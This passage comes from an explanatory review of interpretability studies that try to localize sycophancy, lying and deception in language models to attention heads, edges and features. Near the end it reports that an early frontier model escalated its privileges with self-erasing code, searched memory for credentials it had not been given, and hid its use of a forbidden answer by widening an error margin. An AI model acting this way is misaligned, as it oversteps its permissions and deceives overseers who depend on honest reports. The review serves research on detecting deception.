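The edge count was 699 for refusal and 16,451 for sycophancy, a 24-fold gap, but the two searches differed somewhat. For refusal, the team erased the direction throughout the model and looked for edges that would restore the coordinate. For sycophancy, they replaced the coordinate with its value under the opposite instruction. They warn that edge counts are not directly comparable when the targets differ, so the gap suggests that sycophancy is more diffuse but does not measure how much more.

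### Sycophancy without steering

In all these searches, the coordinate had been altered by hand. The team also looked for the circuit that produces sycophancy when only the instruction changes. They call this the natural contrast, although the model is still following an instruction to be sycophantic rather than flattering a user unprompted.

They measured how strongly the model preferred a stored sycophantic answer to a stored normal one. They also let the model write freely and had the replies graded.

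| Edges in the circuit | Faithfulness | Necessity | Score with only the circuit | Score with the circuit ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,776 | 16.9% | 101.1% | 27.38 | 20.35 |
| 99,979 | 76.8% | 100.2% | 75.07 | 20.46 |

The intact model scored 81.95 on the 32 questions used to grade the smaller circuit and 80.53 on the 64 used for the larger one. It scored 22.84 under the non-sycophantic instruction. Ablating either circuit removes essentially all the sycophancy, but keeping only the smaller circuit preserves almost none of it.

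The team's edge counts for parts of the model imply a total of about 936,000, so the two circuits contain roughly 1% and 11% of all edges. The larger one still falls short of the 85% threshold, but on the graded replies it preserves about 91% of the difference between the two instructions. By the definition used here, sycophancy on instruction looks fairly diffuse in this model. At 1% of the edges, there is a circuit that is necessary for the behavior, but none that comes close to being sufficient.

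Ablating only the 50 highest-ranked edges also lowered the score, from 80.19 to 45.87, while ablating 50 random edges lowered it to 72.02. The 50 highest-ranked edges are closer to a bottleneck, like the 20 edges for animacy, than to a small sycophancy circuit, because they rebuild only 8.7% of the difference in the response coordinate and do not form complete paths from the input.

The random control is important because ablating even 50 random edges made the model lose eight points. The team did not test the behavior with random sets as large as the circuits of 9,776 and 99,979 edges. Ablating 100,000 random edges might also remove most of the sycophancy, so a necessity of 100.2% is weak evidence that the circuit's edges are special. This problem affects the faithfulness figures less, although a random set would help there too.

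### Why the direction explains less than a third

To measure how much of the natural behavior passes through the response direction, the team ran the model with the sycophantic instruction and replaced part of its state at layer 20 with the same part from a run with the opposite instruction. The model's preference for the sycophantic answer was 0.251 under the sycophantic instruction and −0.146 under the opposite one, a shift of 0.397.

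| Part of the state replaced | Preference afterward | Share of the shift removed |
|---|---|---|
| The coordinate along the direction | 0.133 | 29.73% |
| Everything except that coordinate | 0.058 | 48.51% |
| The whole state | −0.070 | 80.80% |

29.73% is a lot for a single number in a vector of more than 3,500, but it leaves most of the shift unexplained. For refusal, restoring the coordinate alone recovered 94% of what the model had lost when the team ablated a reconstruction circuit, though that was a different test. Even replacing the whole state does not remove the entire shift for sycophancy, probably because the replacement covers only the reply and later layers can still use the sycophantic instruction in the prompt.

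A direction can miss so much partly because it is an average. Suppose the sycophantic instruction shifts the model's state by (1, 2) on a question about a poem and by (1, −2) on a question about taxes. The average shift is (1, 0), so the direction leaves out the second number, which is the larger part of both shifts. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu mention a representation with several dimensions as one possible explanation, but their experiments can't determine how many dimensions sycophancy has.

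A direction can nevertheless steer a behavior well while explaining little of it. Imagine that

sycophancy = 0.3a + 0.7b

and that the instruction raises both a and b from 0 to 1. Returning a to 0 removes only 30% of the behavior. But an experimenter who pushes a down to −2.33 removes all of it, with b still at 1. Steering can overpower the rest of the computation by moving a coordinate further than it would ever go naturally. In the test on 300 questions, each push was twice the natural difference between the two instructions. The 2,998-edge circuit therefore shows how the model responds to such a push, which may not be how it produces sycophancy by itself.

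These results come from one model and one family of prompts. The test of whether the smaller connected reconstruction circuits affect behavior used only eight questions, and no humans graded the replies. The 29.73% figure is for a preference between two stored answers, so the direction's share might differ when the model writes its own answer.

### Heads that carry the user's opinion

Studies of caving have pointed to a much smaller set of parts. *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024) used path patching to find the 64 attention heads with the largest effect on a model's response to being challenged, then confirmed their role by ablation. But such a list may include both heads that carry the user's opinion and heads that only output whatever answer the model has settled on.

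Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, separated the two with three versions of each multiple-choice question:

- The plain version offers no opinion, and the model correctly answers D, helium.
- The opinion version adds that the user believes the answer is B, hydrogen, and the model switches to B.
- The relabeled version has no opinion but swaps the labels of helium and hydrogen, so B is now correct.

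The answer changes from D to B in both altered versions. A head that matters for both changes probably helps retrieve answers in general, while a head that matters only in the opinion version probably carries information about the opinion.

Llama-3.1-8B starts retrieving its answer at layer 17, but replacing the last token's state with the one from the plain version starts to restore the correct answer around layer 12. The opinion has therefore reached the last token several layers before the model looks up an answer, and it then biases the lookup.

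A few early attention heads carry most of the opinion's influence on the answer. Chen and colleagues kept only questions on which the opinion changed the model's answer, so the sycophancy rate started at 100%. Replacing the outputs of four of the model's 1,024 heads with their values from the same question without the opinion reduced the rate to 13.5%. The signal was more spread out in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, where replacing ten heads reduced the rate to 18.6% and 23.0%, respectively.

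These heads seem to carry something like "the option the user named" rather than the answer itself. Moving one head's output into an unrelated question raised the probability of the original wrong answer only about a fifth as much as moving an answer-retrieval head's output did. Eight of the ten most important heads were the same when the user described hydrogen as the lightest element without naming it, so the heads are probably not just copying a word or letter.

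*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) is consistent with this account. It reports that the late heads that most influence the final choice mostly copy the option they attend to, and that persuasion works largely by changing where they attend. An early signal marks the user's option, and the late heads then copy it instead of the correct one.

Seven of the ten strongest early heads in the instruction-tuned Llama were already among the top ten in the base model. The ten strongest had more than twice the effect in the instruction-tuned model that they had in the base model, while the answer-retrieval heads hardly changed. Instruction tuning thus seems to have amplified an existing mechanism.

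### When the user only expresses doubt

If the user asks "Are you sure?" without proposing another answer, the model has no alternative to copy. Chen and colleagues found that only four of the top ten early heads for this kind of pushback were shared with a stated opinion. Several of the heads specific to pushback encoded the original correct answer, and the team infers that these heads suppress it. A model can therefore give in to pushback and to a stated opinion through largely different heads, though the two look much the same to the user.

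Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) studied how two smaller models respond to pushback in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*. They trained probes throughout each model to distinguish replies in which the model gave in from replies in which it kept its answer. Nearly the whole model contained this information, and a probe on Gemma-3-4B's residual stream at layer 15 was right 99.6% of the time. Only a few attention heads in the middle layers were strongly informative.

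Steering those heads worked better than steering MLP layers or the residual stream. In Llama-3.2-3B, the share of correct answers that the model abandoned fell from 51.7% to 25.0%. In Gemma, it fell only from 40.7% to 34.4%. Steering Llama's heads in random directions also lowered its share, to 42.7%, so part of its improvement may have little to do with sycophancy. On a broader set of exam questions, steering Llama's heads did no better than instructing it to stay truthful.

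The study shows where an intervention is effective, which is a weaker claim than identifying the mechanism. When the model caved, its replies often opened with phrases such as an apology, and the selected heads attended strongly to those phrases as well as to the user's doubt. So some of what the probes detected may be the model's wording after it had begun to give in. Genadi and colleagues did not ablate the heads to test whether caving depends on them.

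### A circuit shared with lying

When a model agrees with a user's false claim, its activations may not register the error, or they may register it without changing the reply. To find out which happens, *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) compared two tasks in twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In one, a user states a right or wrong answer and asks "Am I correct?" In the other, the model judges whether a statement is true or false. For each task, Pandey ranked the attention heads by how much their output differed between true and false claims.

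The rankings overlapped heavily. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the top 15 heads for one task were also in the top 15 for the other, when about one would be expected by chance. The shared fraction ranged from 40% to 87% across the models. Unrelated tasks shared some heads, but far fewer. Across 275 edges tested in Gemma, an edge's effect on sycophancy had a correlation of 0.993 with its effect on judging facts. Many of the same heads also ranked highly when the model was instructed to lie.

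Setting the 13 shared heads in Gemma to zero raised the sycophancy rate from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on judging facts went from 69% to 70%. So in Gemma, the "sycophancy circuit" mostly restrains sycophancy. It carries a signal that the claim is wrong, and without that signal the model agrees more often. Pandey concludes that these models register the error and agree anyway. The activations support the first part of that conclusion, at least in the sense that they distinguish true claims from false ones.

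The effect varied by model. Zeroing the shared heads in Qwen3-8B lowered the sycophancy rate by 61 points, from 100%. In Llama-3.1-70B, replacing 57 shared heads with their average outputs raised the rate by 3.5 points, which could be due to chance. Removing the whole sycophancy direction from that model's residual stream did raise it, by 10.5 points. Pandey attributes the heads' weak effect to redundancy in large models. This is plausible because the 57 heads are only about 1% of the total, but these heads could also be less important at that scale.

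Pandey also ablated every attention head and restored only the top few shared ones. With a single head restored, Phi-4 agreed with 41% of wrong claims, but the intact model agrees with only 1%. The result therefore doesn't show that the head is sufficient for the model's normal behavior. With nearly all attention gone, the model can hardly use the question and may be agreeing regardless of the claim.

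Meta's update from Llama-3.1-70B to Llama-3.3-70B cut the sycophancy rate from 39% to 3.5%, but the number of shared heads among the top 72 fell only from 57 to 51. Training can evidently change whether a model gives in to the user while leaving the parts that register the error largely in place.

### Whether the findings conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from what each experiment compares.

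| Study | What differs between the prompts or replies | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | A wrong opinion is present or absent | Replace four heads in Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophancy falls from 100% to 13.5% |
| Genadi and colleagues | The reply caves or holds firm | Steer selected heads in Llama-3.2-3B | Caving falls from 51.7% to 25.0% |
| Pandey | The user's answer is right or wrong | Zero 13 heads in Gemma-2-2B | Sycophancy rises from 28% to 81% |
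| Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu | The instruction calls for sycophancy or not | Keep only 99,979 edges in Qwen2.5-7B | 76.8% of the preference remains |

Removing heads lowers sycophancy in the top row and raises it in Pandey's, but these results are compatible. Both of Pandey's prompts contain an opinion, so comparing them excludes heads that only encode which answer the user prefers and leaves those sensitive to whether the answer is true. Chen and colleagues make this criticism. The heads they identify push the model toward the user's answer, while Pandey's heads in Gemma push against a false one, and a model can contain both kinds.

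The disagreement over how sycophancy relates to truth is harder to resolve. Genadi and colleagues found that their sycophancy direction had a slightly negative cosine with a known truth direction, −0.22 on average, and that steering toward truth did little to stop caving. Pandey found positive cosines, averaging between 0.43 and 0.81 among the top heads of six models, and attributes the earlier result to differences in prompt format. But the earlier study also used doubt instead of a stated answer, which may involve different heads, so prompt format may not fully explain the discrepancy.

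The four heads in Llama and the 99,979 edges in Qwen differ less than they appear to, because they come from different tests. Replacing the four heads tests whether they are necessary. The nearest equivalent in Qwen is cutting 50 edges, which also had a large effect. Chen and colleagues did not ablate everything outside their heads to see whether the sycophancy survived. A circuit that passed that test would also need the answer-retrieval heads and whatever feeds them, so it might be far larger than four heads.

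The difference in tasks probably explains much of the remaining gap. A stated opinion appears in one place in a quiz prompt and changes one letter of output, while an instruction to be sycophantic can change the praise, tone and content of an entire reply. If agreement and praise have separate directions, as Vennemeyer and colleagues found, the broad circuit in Qwen may be several smaller circuits that the search merged, much as a search on mixed prompts merged addition with the box task. Searching for agreement and praise separately in the same model would test this. If each circuit came out small, much of the apparent diffuseness would come from grouping different behaviors under the label "sycophancy".

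## Attempts to localize deception

A circuit search needs prompts, contrasting prompts and measurements, and all three are harder to get for deception than for sycophancy. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. Whether a reply fits this definition depends on what the model represents as true, what it is trying to achieve, and what it expects the listener to conclude. When a model tells an inspector that stolen documents are secure, the same words are a lie if the model represents the documents as stolen, a mistake if it doesn't, and a line of dialogue if it treats the inspector as a character in a story.

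Smith and colleagues adapt a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape. An opossum that plays dead responds to a threat by instinct. A poker player who bluffs acts on a belief about what the opponent will think, and would play differently if that belief changed. Only the poker player is deceiving strategically. The distinction matters for localization because a reflex could have a very small circuit. If developers train a model to give wrong answers to any user named Alice, a few components might detect the name and switch the answer. Finding those components would reveal little about how a model plans to mislead someone.

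Deception can also span many tokens. A seller hiding a car's faulty brakes may write several accurate sentences that never mention the brakes, so there is no false token to measure.

### What one pair of prompts compares

Even a simple pair of prompts can differ in more than deception. One is "What is the capital of Australia?" The other puts "Tell a lie or deceive the user." before the same question. The model answers "Canberra" to the first and perhaps "Sydney" to the second. Swapping values between the two runs would pick up components that do any of the following jobs.

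| Difference between the prompts | What the component might do | A prompt that would help separate it |
|---|---|---|
| Only one has an extra instruction | Follow instructions | "Answer in capital letters" |
| Only one contains the word "lie" | Register the topic of lying | "My brother told a lie yesterday," then the question |
| Only one calls for a wrong city | Suppress "Canberra" and choose another city | "Name an Australian city that is not the capital" |

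Even with these extra prompts, nobody in the exchange is deceived, because the person who asked for the lie expects it. The model is only following the instruction.

Instead of instructing a model to lie, researchers can give it a reason to, but Smith and colleagues found problems with this approach too. In one scenario from MASK, a test of honesty, the model plays an agent guarding a secret facility, and the president asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro said they were, but it also described the agent's rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. When asked who would write prompts like those in MASK, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

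In another test, the user says that a correct answer to a biology question will help build a weapon, and demands a reply of a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then told the user the error was deliberate, which suggests it wasn't trying to deceive them. It may have been compromising between refusing and obeying the demand for one letter.

A prompt can also change what the model represents as true. When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, Gemini kept saying so under most questioning. Smith and colleagues think the prompt changed the model's belief about its identity rather than making it lie. An ablation study of these three cases might find the components a model uses for writing fiction, refusing requests and describing itself.

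Researchers usually check a model's beliefs by asking the same question in different words, but a model that is keeping up a lie may repeat it. Biologists can often infer what an animal believes from what it does, because they can safely assume that it wants food or safety. With a language model, both the belief and the aim are uncertain. Many researchers therefore study lying more broadly, as stating something the model represents as false, whether or not the statement misleads anyone.

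### Lying on instruction

Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, told LLaMA-2-70b-chat either to be honest or to lie, then asked whether simple statements were true. The model was right more than 95% of the time with the best honest prompts, and often less than 5% of the time with the best lying prompts. Guessing would give about 50%, so to score that low the model must have used information about which statements were true.

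Probes support this. Up to about layer 23 of the model's 80, many probes that detected whether a statement was true in the honest runs also worked on the lying runs. After that, the accuracy of some fell to 10%, so they usually gave the opposite of the correct answer. The model seems to represent the truth first and then reverse it.

The team next copied attention-head outputs from honest runs into lying runs. Copying all the heads in layers 19 to 23 raised accuracy from 2% to 63%. They then left out one head at a time and kept the 46 heads, 0.9% of the model's total, whose omission lowered accuracy. Copying only these 46 worked better than copying every head in the five layers, perhaps because some of the others counteracted the change.

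| Topic | Honest prompt | Lying prompt with honest values in 46 heads | Honest prompt with lying values in 46 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 96.2% | 83.0% | 19.5% |
| Cities | 83.9% | 68.8% | 48.2% |
| Companies | 98.4% | 72.1% | 9.3% |
| Animals | 89.9% | 63.5% | 13.1% |
| Inventions | 81.1% | 40.2% | 35.4% |
| Chemical elements | 64.8% | 46.0% | 40.0% |

The 46 heads were selected using only 50 statements about science and one pair of prompts, so their effect on statements about companies and animals is impressive. But randomly scrambling the model's answers would also raise a lying model's accuracy from 4% to 50%. The results for inventions and elements are therefore weak evidence that intervening on the heads restored honesty, though the results for the other four topics are stronger.

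One of Campbell and colleagues' "lying" prompts instructs the model to output "True" for false statements and "False" for true ones. Following this instruction means swapping labels and involves no dishonesty. If the same 46 heads carry out that swap, they handle negation, which is needed for lying but also for answering questions phrased in the negative.

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, found an even smaller set by ablation. They used prompts like the pair about Australia, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and defined

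P(hallucination) = 1 − P(truth)

P(lying) = 1 − P(truth | intent to lie)

The first is the model's ordinary error rate, and the second is its error rate when something in the prompt calls for a lie. They searched for heads greedily, zeroing each of the 1,024 heads in turn and keeping the one that most reduced lying. They then looked for the head that reduced lying most when zeroed along with those already chosen, and repeated this step. Choosing 12 heads this way takes about 12,000 tests, while testing every possible set of 12 would take roughly 2.6 × 10²⁷. The method can find a backup head once the main head is zeroed, but it can miss a pair of heads if zeroing either one alone has no effect.

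The test questions were ones the model got wrong less than 10% of the time when asked plainly and more than 90% of the time when told to lie. Zeroing the top 12 heads lowered the error rate under the instruction to lie to about the ordinary rate, so about 1% of the heads are necessary for this kind of lying. With 20 heads zeroed, the model gave a correct biography of Jeff Bezos even though the prompt asked for a made-up one.

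The 12 heads may only pass along the instruction to lie. Chat models place a few fixed formatting tokens between the user's message and the reply. Huan and colleagues found that these tokens attend to the question's subject around layer 10 and to words such as "lie" around layers 11 and 12, and that the result reaches the final token around layer 13. Blocking these routes disrupted the lie. Without them, a model may answer as if it had not been asked to lie.

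The researchers concluded that the formatting tokens serve as a scratchpad specifically for lying, because zeroing MLP layers at those tokens disrupted lies and had little effect on truthful answers. But only the lying prompt contained an extra instruction to process. An instruction to answer in French would have been a fairer comparison.

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) sets out further conditions for trusting results like these. The effect should exceed that of ablating random heads, including random heads from the same layers, on examples that played no part in the selection. The task must leave room for the score to fall. Researchers also have to zero the head in the right place. An attention layer computes its heads separately and then mixes their outputs:

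layer output = z₁W₁ + z₂W₂ + … + zₙWₙ

Setting z₁ to zero removes the first head. A programmer can easily make the mistake of zeroing the first stretch of numbers in the layer's *output* instead, which removes a little of every head.

Huan and colleagues found that most individual heads in layers 13 and 15 had little effect on lying. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't show what zeroing 12 random heads from the same layers would do.

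They also steered the model along directions computed from pairs of lying and truthful prompts. This raised the share of honest answers from 20% to 60% when the prompt called for a lie, while accuracy on a broad exam benchmark fell from 61.3% to 59.7%. Steering toward honesty also improved the trade-off between honesty and sales for a simulated sales agent whose prompt did not explicitly tell it to lie, so the directions may capture more than obedience to an explicit instruction to lie.

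Pandey found a circuit for sycophancy that overlaps with one for lying. Pandey also patched attention heads one at a time in three models of up to 8 billion parameters, and found that the heads' effects on sycophancy and lying had correlations between 0.49 and 0.93.

### Ten features for keeping a secret

Attention heads and MLP layers often serve several functions, so some researchers divide them into smaller units. A transcoder is a substitute for an MLP layer, trained to produce nearly the same output using a large set of units called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features respond to a recognizable theme. Researchers can trace how features influence one another and draw the result as an attribution graph, with features as nodes.

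Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, tried to localize deception in Qwen3-4B. Each of their 100 prompts contained a random string, an instruction to keep it hidden, and a user's request for it. They counted a reply as deceptive if the model withheld the string. By that rule, even "I can't share that" is deceptive, although it misleads nobody, so the experiment is better described as a study of secret-keeping on instruction.

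The researchers started from words such as "hidden" and "private," followed the graph toward the output, and kept features that could change the result when steered. This gave a list of 112, though a few appear more than once under different labels. The ten most common features appeared in 55% to 95% of the prompts. To steer them, the team used

amplified value = x + 5x = 6x

reversed value = x − 5x = −4x

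where x is the feature's normal activation. Ablation would set the value to zero, so reversing a feature is a much stronger push and, as with steering for sycophancy, doesn't show that the behavior normally depends on the feature.

| Change to the ten features | Prompts where the model had revealed the string | Prompts where it had withheld it |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified | 21% switched to withholding | 50% switched to revealing |
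| Reversed | None switched | All switched to revealing |

Reversing the features broke secrecy every time. But amplifying them, which should have strengthened secrecy, also broke it in half the cases where the model had kept the secret. A large change in either direction may stop the model from following the instruction, so the perfect score for reversal overstates how cleanly these features control secrecy.

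As controls, the team used 100 random groups of ten features from the rest of their list. The top ten had a stronger effect than these groups, but the controls were also related to secrecy. The result therefore doesn't show how the top ten compare with unrelated features, which might also disrupt the model when multiplied by −4.

Two of the ten, labeled "obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality," each fed into six features in the cluster. Reversing just these two made the model reveal the string in every case, compared with an average of 45.8% for the 28 pairs among the other eight. Amplifying them led to withholding in 17.3% of cases, compared with 3.7%. The graph had correctly identified an effective pair. However, Lim and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001, and a ranking against only 28 pairs can't support one much below 0.03.

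### Removing features and retraining

If a small set of features produces deception, removing them should stop it permanently. *Cyclic Ablation* (Kapelko, 2025) tried to test this in DistilGPT-2, which has 82 million parameters. GPT-4 wrote 1,000 truthful and 1,000 deceptive statements. Kapelko then applied sparse autoencoders to the MLPs in layers 2 and 3. Sparse autoencoders break a layer's activations into features, much as transcoders do.

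Each of the ten cycles had three steps:

1. Score the features and ablate up to 50 of the highest-scoring ones.
2. Retrain the model for five passes through the deceptive statements only.
3. Measure the deception score and the model's perplexity on ordinary text, which rises as its predictions get worse.

The deception score dropped after every ablation and recovered during retraining, often to a higher level than before. Over the ten cycles, perplexity rose 36%, from about 41.5 to 56.5. Kapelko concludes that deception is redundant, widely distributed and entangled with general language ability.

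The scoring rule undermines much of that conclusion. For each feature f,

score = (maximum activation of f on deceptive statements) / (average activation of f on truthful statements + ε)

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Because the rule compares a maximum with an average, rare features score highly whatever they represent. Suppose one feature reaches 10 on a single statement in each set of 1,000 and is otherwise silent. It is equally common in both sets, yet its score is about 10/0.01 = 1,000. Another feature is at 2 on every deceptive statement and 1 on every truthful one. It separates the sets perfectly and scores only 2.

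The score is also calculated from activations, not from what the model writes. Kapelko sets the ablated features to zero when recalculating it, so it is nearly guaranteed to drop after ablation, even if the model's statements haven't changed. The later recovery shows that new features became active on deceptive text, which is unsurprising after training on that text.

Even with a better score, recovery after retraining would not show that deception was redundant in the original model. The retraining data included examples of the behavior that the ablation was meant to remove, so the model could have relearned it, much as growing worms developed a new route after losing AVD.

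The model's general ability declined, but the cause is uncertain. Perplexity rose mainly during retraining, and repeated training on 1,000 deceptive statements could harm a small model even without ablation. Kapelko acknowledges that ablating random features for comparison would have made the evidence stronger. Retraining the model without ablation would be an equally useful comparison.

### When nobody asks the model to deceive

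In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) studied deception without telling the model to lie or writing a contrasting prompt. They built five settings in which deception is advantageous: a card game with bluffing, a guide paid for each instruction given in a maze, a financial adviser on commission, a used-car seller, and a job candidate negotiating an offer. A program with access to the hidden facts labels the result. For example, it labels the candidate deceptive for claiming a better outside offer than the candidate has.

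The four models they tested write out their reasoning before they act. Because the models choose words partly at random, the same prompt can lead to an honest reply on one run and a deceptive one on another. The researchers also stopped deceptive runs after a given sentence, sampled 50 continuations from there, and counted how many ended in deception. The change caused by sentence k is

Δₖ = P(deception after sentence k) − P(deception after sentence k − 1)

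They call the sentence a point of commitment if Δₖ exceeds 0.3. A jump from 0.2 to 0.7 qualifies, but a climb from 0.1 to 0.7 in steps of 0.15 has no such point, even though the total increase is larger.

At each point of commitment, the researchers compared the deceptive sentence with an honest one that the model had also produced from the same prompt and preceding reasoning. They estimated each attention head's importance with attribution patching, then replaced the top heads' outputs in the deceptive run with those from the honest run. They chose the heads using only the card game.

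| Model | Deceptive runs with a point of commitment | Heads replaced | Share of all heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 58.2% | 32 | 4.1% |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 40.6% | 8 | 0.8% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 26.1% | 64 | 3.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16.0% | 128 | 8.3% |

In the card game, replacing these heads lowered the average probability of each token in the deceptive sentence by 45.5% to 75.4%, depending on the model. Replacing the same heads in the other four settings lowered it by 30.7% to 77.3%. Replacing random heads, including ones from the same layers, typically had an effect below 15%, though the effect was about 27% in GPT-OSS-20B. Inserting values from unrelated deceptive runs also had less effect than inserting honest ones, so the drop is at least partly due to the honest values themselves.

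The transfer to new settings is the strongest sign so far that different kinds of uninstructed deception share some parts. But in three of the four models, most deceptive runs had no point of commitment, and the head experiments provide no evidence about those runs. The measure also covers only one particular sentence. Halving the probability of each token makes a 20-token sentence about a million times less likely, but the model could still express the same deception in other words.

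The effect was smaller in a behavioral test. Merrill and Srivastava steered the selected heads of Qwen-7B toward honesty for the first 50 tokens after the chosen points, then let the model continue normally. Deception fell from 63.0% to 51.9% on average. They regard this drop as a lower bound because the steering was brief and the model could commit to deception again later.

Their labels are based on the model's behavior rather than its intent, so any move that lengthens the maze route counts as deceptive, even an honest mistake. The models may also treat selling a car or bluffing at cards as a role they have been asked to play. Still, a confound specific to card games couldn't easily explain an effect on financial advice. Surface wording is also an unlikely explanation. In new settings, classifiers that used only words predicted points of commitment little better than chance (AUC at most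 0.544), while classifiers that used attention patterns reached 0.64 to 0.73.

*Representations in Motion* (2026) also moves from instructed to uninstructed lies. It reports that the attention heads with the largest individual effects were concentrated in layers 13 to 15. For the uninstructed case, GPT-4o wrote role-playing prompts with a strong incentive to lie, such as one about a salesperson who badly needs a high reward. Here the paper examines how directions for factual truth rotate from layer to layer. This compares representations but does not test whether the same heads are necessary.

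### Concealment in a frontier model

The most natural examples come from Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks. It describes two cover-ups by early versions of the model during internal coding work. In one, the model lacked permission to edit some files, so it injected code that would run with greater privileges and then erase itself. In the other, a database search accidentally returned an answer the model had been told not to look at. The model submitted that number and widened the margin of error so the result would not look suspicious.

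Features associated with concealment or strategic manipulation were active in both cases. No worrying features were active during the accidental search, and features for cheating became active only after the answer appeared. This timing makes it more likely that the features track something about the cover-up itself. But two transcripts are too few to establish how reliable the features are, and Anthropic did not report ablating them to see whether the cover-ups would stop. The company says it has not seen this behavior in the final version.

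Anthropic's steering experiments on a related problem show why a feature's label may be a poor guide to its effect. In one session, the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials it had not been given. Weakening a feature for unsafe and risky code made the model pursue the task by ordinary means. Strengthening the same feature also made the search less frequent, because the model more often recognized the danger and refused. In some other settings, strengthening a feature moderately encouraged the bad action, but strengthening it further suppressed the action. Anthropic suggests that such a feature represents both the forbidden act and the fact that it is wrong.

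Removing a neuron like PLM eliminates a response. But if a feature in a language model can both prompt an action and help the model reject it, removing that feature might make the model safer in one situation and less safe in another.

Deception and concealment became modestly less common during the later stages of training, but Anthropic could not trace changes in misaligned behavior to particular representations. The causal effects of individual features often changed during training, so a circuit found in one version of the model might not work the same way in the next.

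### Heads and features, but few edges

| Study | What the researchers changed | What led to the deception |
|---|---|---|
| Campbell and colleagues | Attention heads | Instruction to lie |
| Huan and colleagues | Heads, MLP layers, attention between tokens, directions | Mainly an instruction to lie |
| Lim and colleagues | Features | Instruction to keep a secret |
| Kapelko | Features | Training on deceptive statements |
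| Merrill and Srivastava | Heads, and directions at those heads | Incentives |
| Anthropic | Features and directions | Problems met during coding tasks |

None of these experiments ablated edges the way the indirect-object experiments did. Huan and colleagues came closest by blocking attention from the formatting tokens to the word "lie". This cuts a route between token positions, but the route runs through every head in several layers. Lim and colleagues traced edges between features but steered only the features. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, lists attribution graphs among the tools used in its alignment assessment, so the company has at least tried to trace such connections in a frontier model.

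The small head counts also come from tests that leave the rest of the model running. As with the four sycophancy heads in Llama, the researchers did not overwrite everything outside the chosen heads to see whether the model still lied.

Researchers could use Merrill and Srivastava's paired sentences for the contrasting runs in an edge search. But the sentences differ in wording and length, so researchers would have to decide which tokens correspond. They would also need to score many possible deceptive replies, or the search might find a circuit for one phrase.

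Deception may have no single circuit for such a search to find. Smith and colleagues compare it to a discovered attack in chess, in which moving one piece exposes an attack by another. A chess program can use this tactic often without a component dedicated to it, because it finds each instance through a general search for good moves. A language model that plans well might likewise deceive whenever deception helps with a task, using the same parts it uses for other planning. Ablating those parts would reduce deception by making the model worse at planning. To rule this out in the five settings with incentives, researchers would have to show that the model can still make honest plans of similar difficulty after the selected heads are replaced.

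## Which lessons carry over from worm to model

In the worm, ablation best explained quick reflexes. A language model that deceives people by planning well is a much harder case. But researchers have far more control over a model than over a worm, and some problems that held worm biologists back for decades do not arise in a model.

### What is easier in a model

In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, interpretability researcher Chris Olah lists advantages of studying artificial neural networks over biological ones. One is that a researcher can record every unit's response to as many inputs as they like, with no laboratory work. In the worm, Randi and colleagues needed 113 animals to measure about two-thirds of the neuron pairs in the head.

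The strength of every connection in a language model is also available from the start, whereas *Visualizing Weights* points out that a connectome shows only which weights are not zero.

A model given the same prompt also computes the same internal values each time, apart from small rounding differences, whereas the same stimulation often produced different responses in the same worm at different times. Researchers can cut any combination of the model's edges and restore it a moment later, so the model, unlike a growing worm, has no time to reorganize.

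Sudden ablations can also mislead. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on a brain region in zebra finches. Briefly silencing the region disrupts the bird's song at once, but after permanent damage to the region, the song recovers. The brief silencing apparently disrupted other regions that normally receive signals from this one, making it look more essential than it was. Ablating a component of a model could exaggerate its role in the same way.

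Within a single forward pass, a model's graph also includes every signal, whereas the worm's wiring diagram omits neuropeptides, which can drift between cells that share no synapse. The graph of one pass is less complete for a longer reply, because the model takes its own earlier words as input, and an agent may save notes to a file and open them later. These influences travel through text rather than along the edges of that graph. A deception that takes several paragraphs could depend on them, but researchers can read the text.

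### What is harder in a model

The worm's wiring diagram narrows the search for a circuit. Chalfie and colleagues could start from the touch cells and follow their synapses to a short list of candidate neurons. In the fruit fly, researchers built a network from the measured connections among 64 cell types in the motion-detection pathways, then trained the unknown connection strengths until the network could detect motion. Its predictions agreed with recordings of real neurons in 26 studies, so the wiring had ruled out many wrong answers.

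A transformer's layout rules out almost no candidate circuits, because every component has an edge to every later one. A copy of the model with random weights has the same graph but can't complete a sentence. The trained model differs in what its edges carry, which changes with the prompt.

Model components also serve many purposes. In Llama-3.2-3B, Li and Subramani found 17 components that belonged to the circuits for all six of their tasks. Fourteen were MLP layers and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, whatever the prompt was about. Worm neurons such as ADL can also have several functions, but an MLP layer with thousands of units can serve far more purposes than a single cell.

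Another advantage of the worm is that AVA is the same neuron in every animal, so one laboratory can build on what another learned about it in 1985. An attention head in Llama has no obvious counterpart in Qwen, and developers replace their models every few months. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that the algorithm a circuit carries out can stay fairly consistent across training and model size even when the components change. If so, a description of the algorithm, such as "early heads mark the user's option and late heads copy it," is more likely to apply to the next model than a list of heads.

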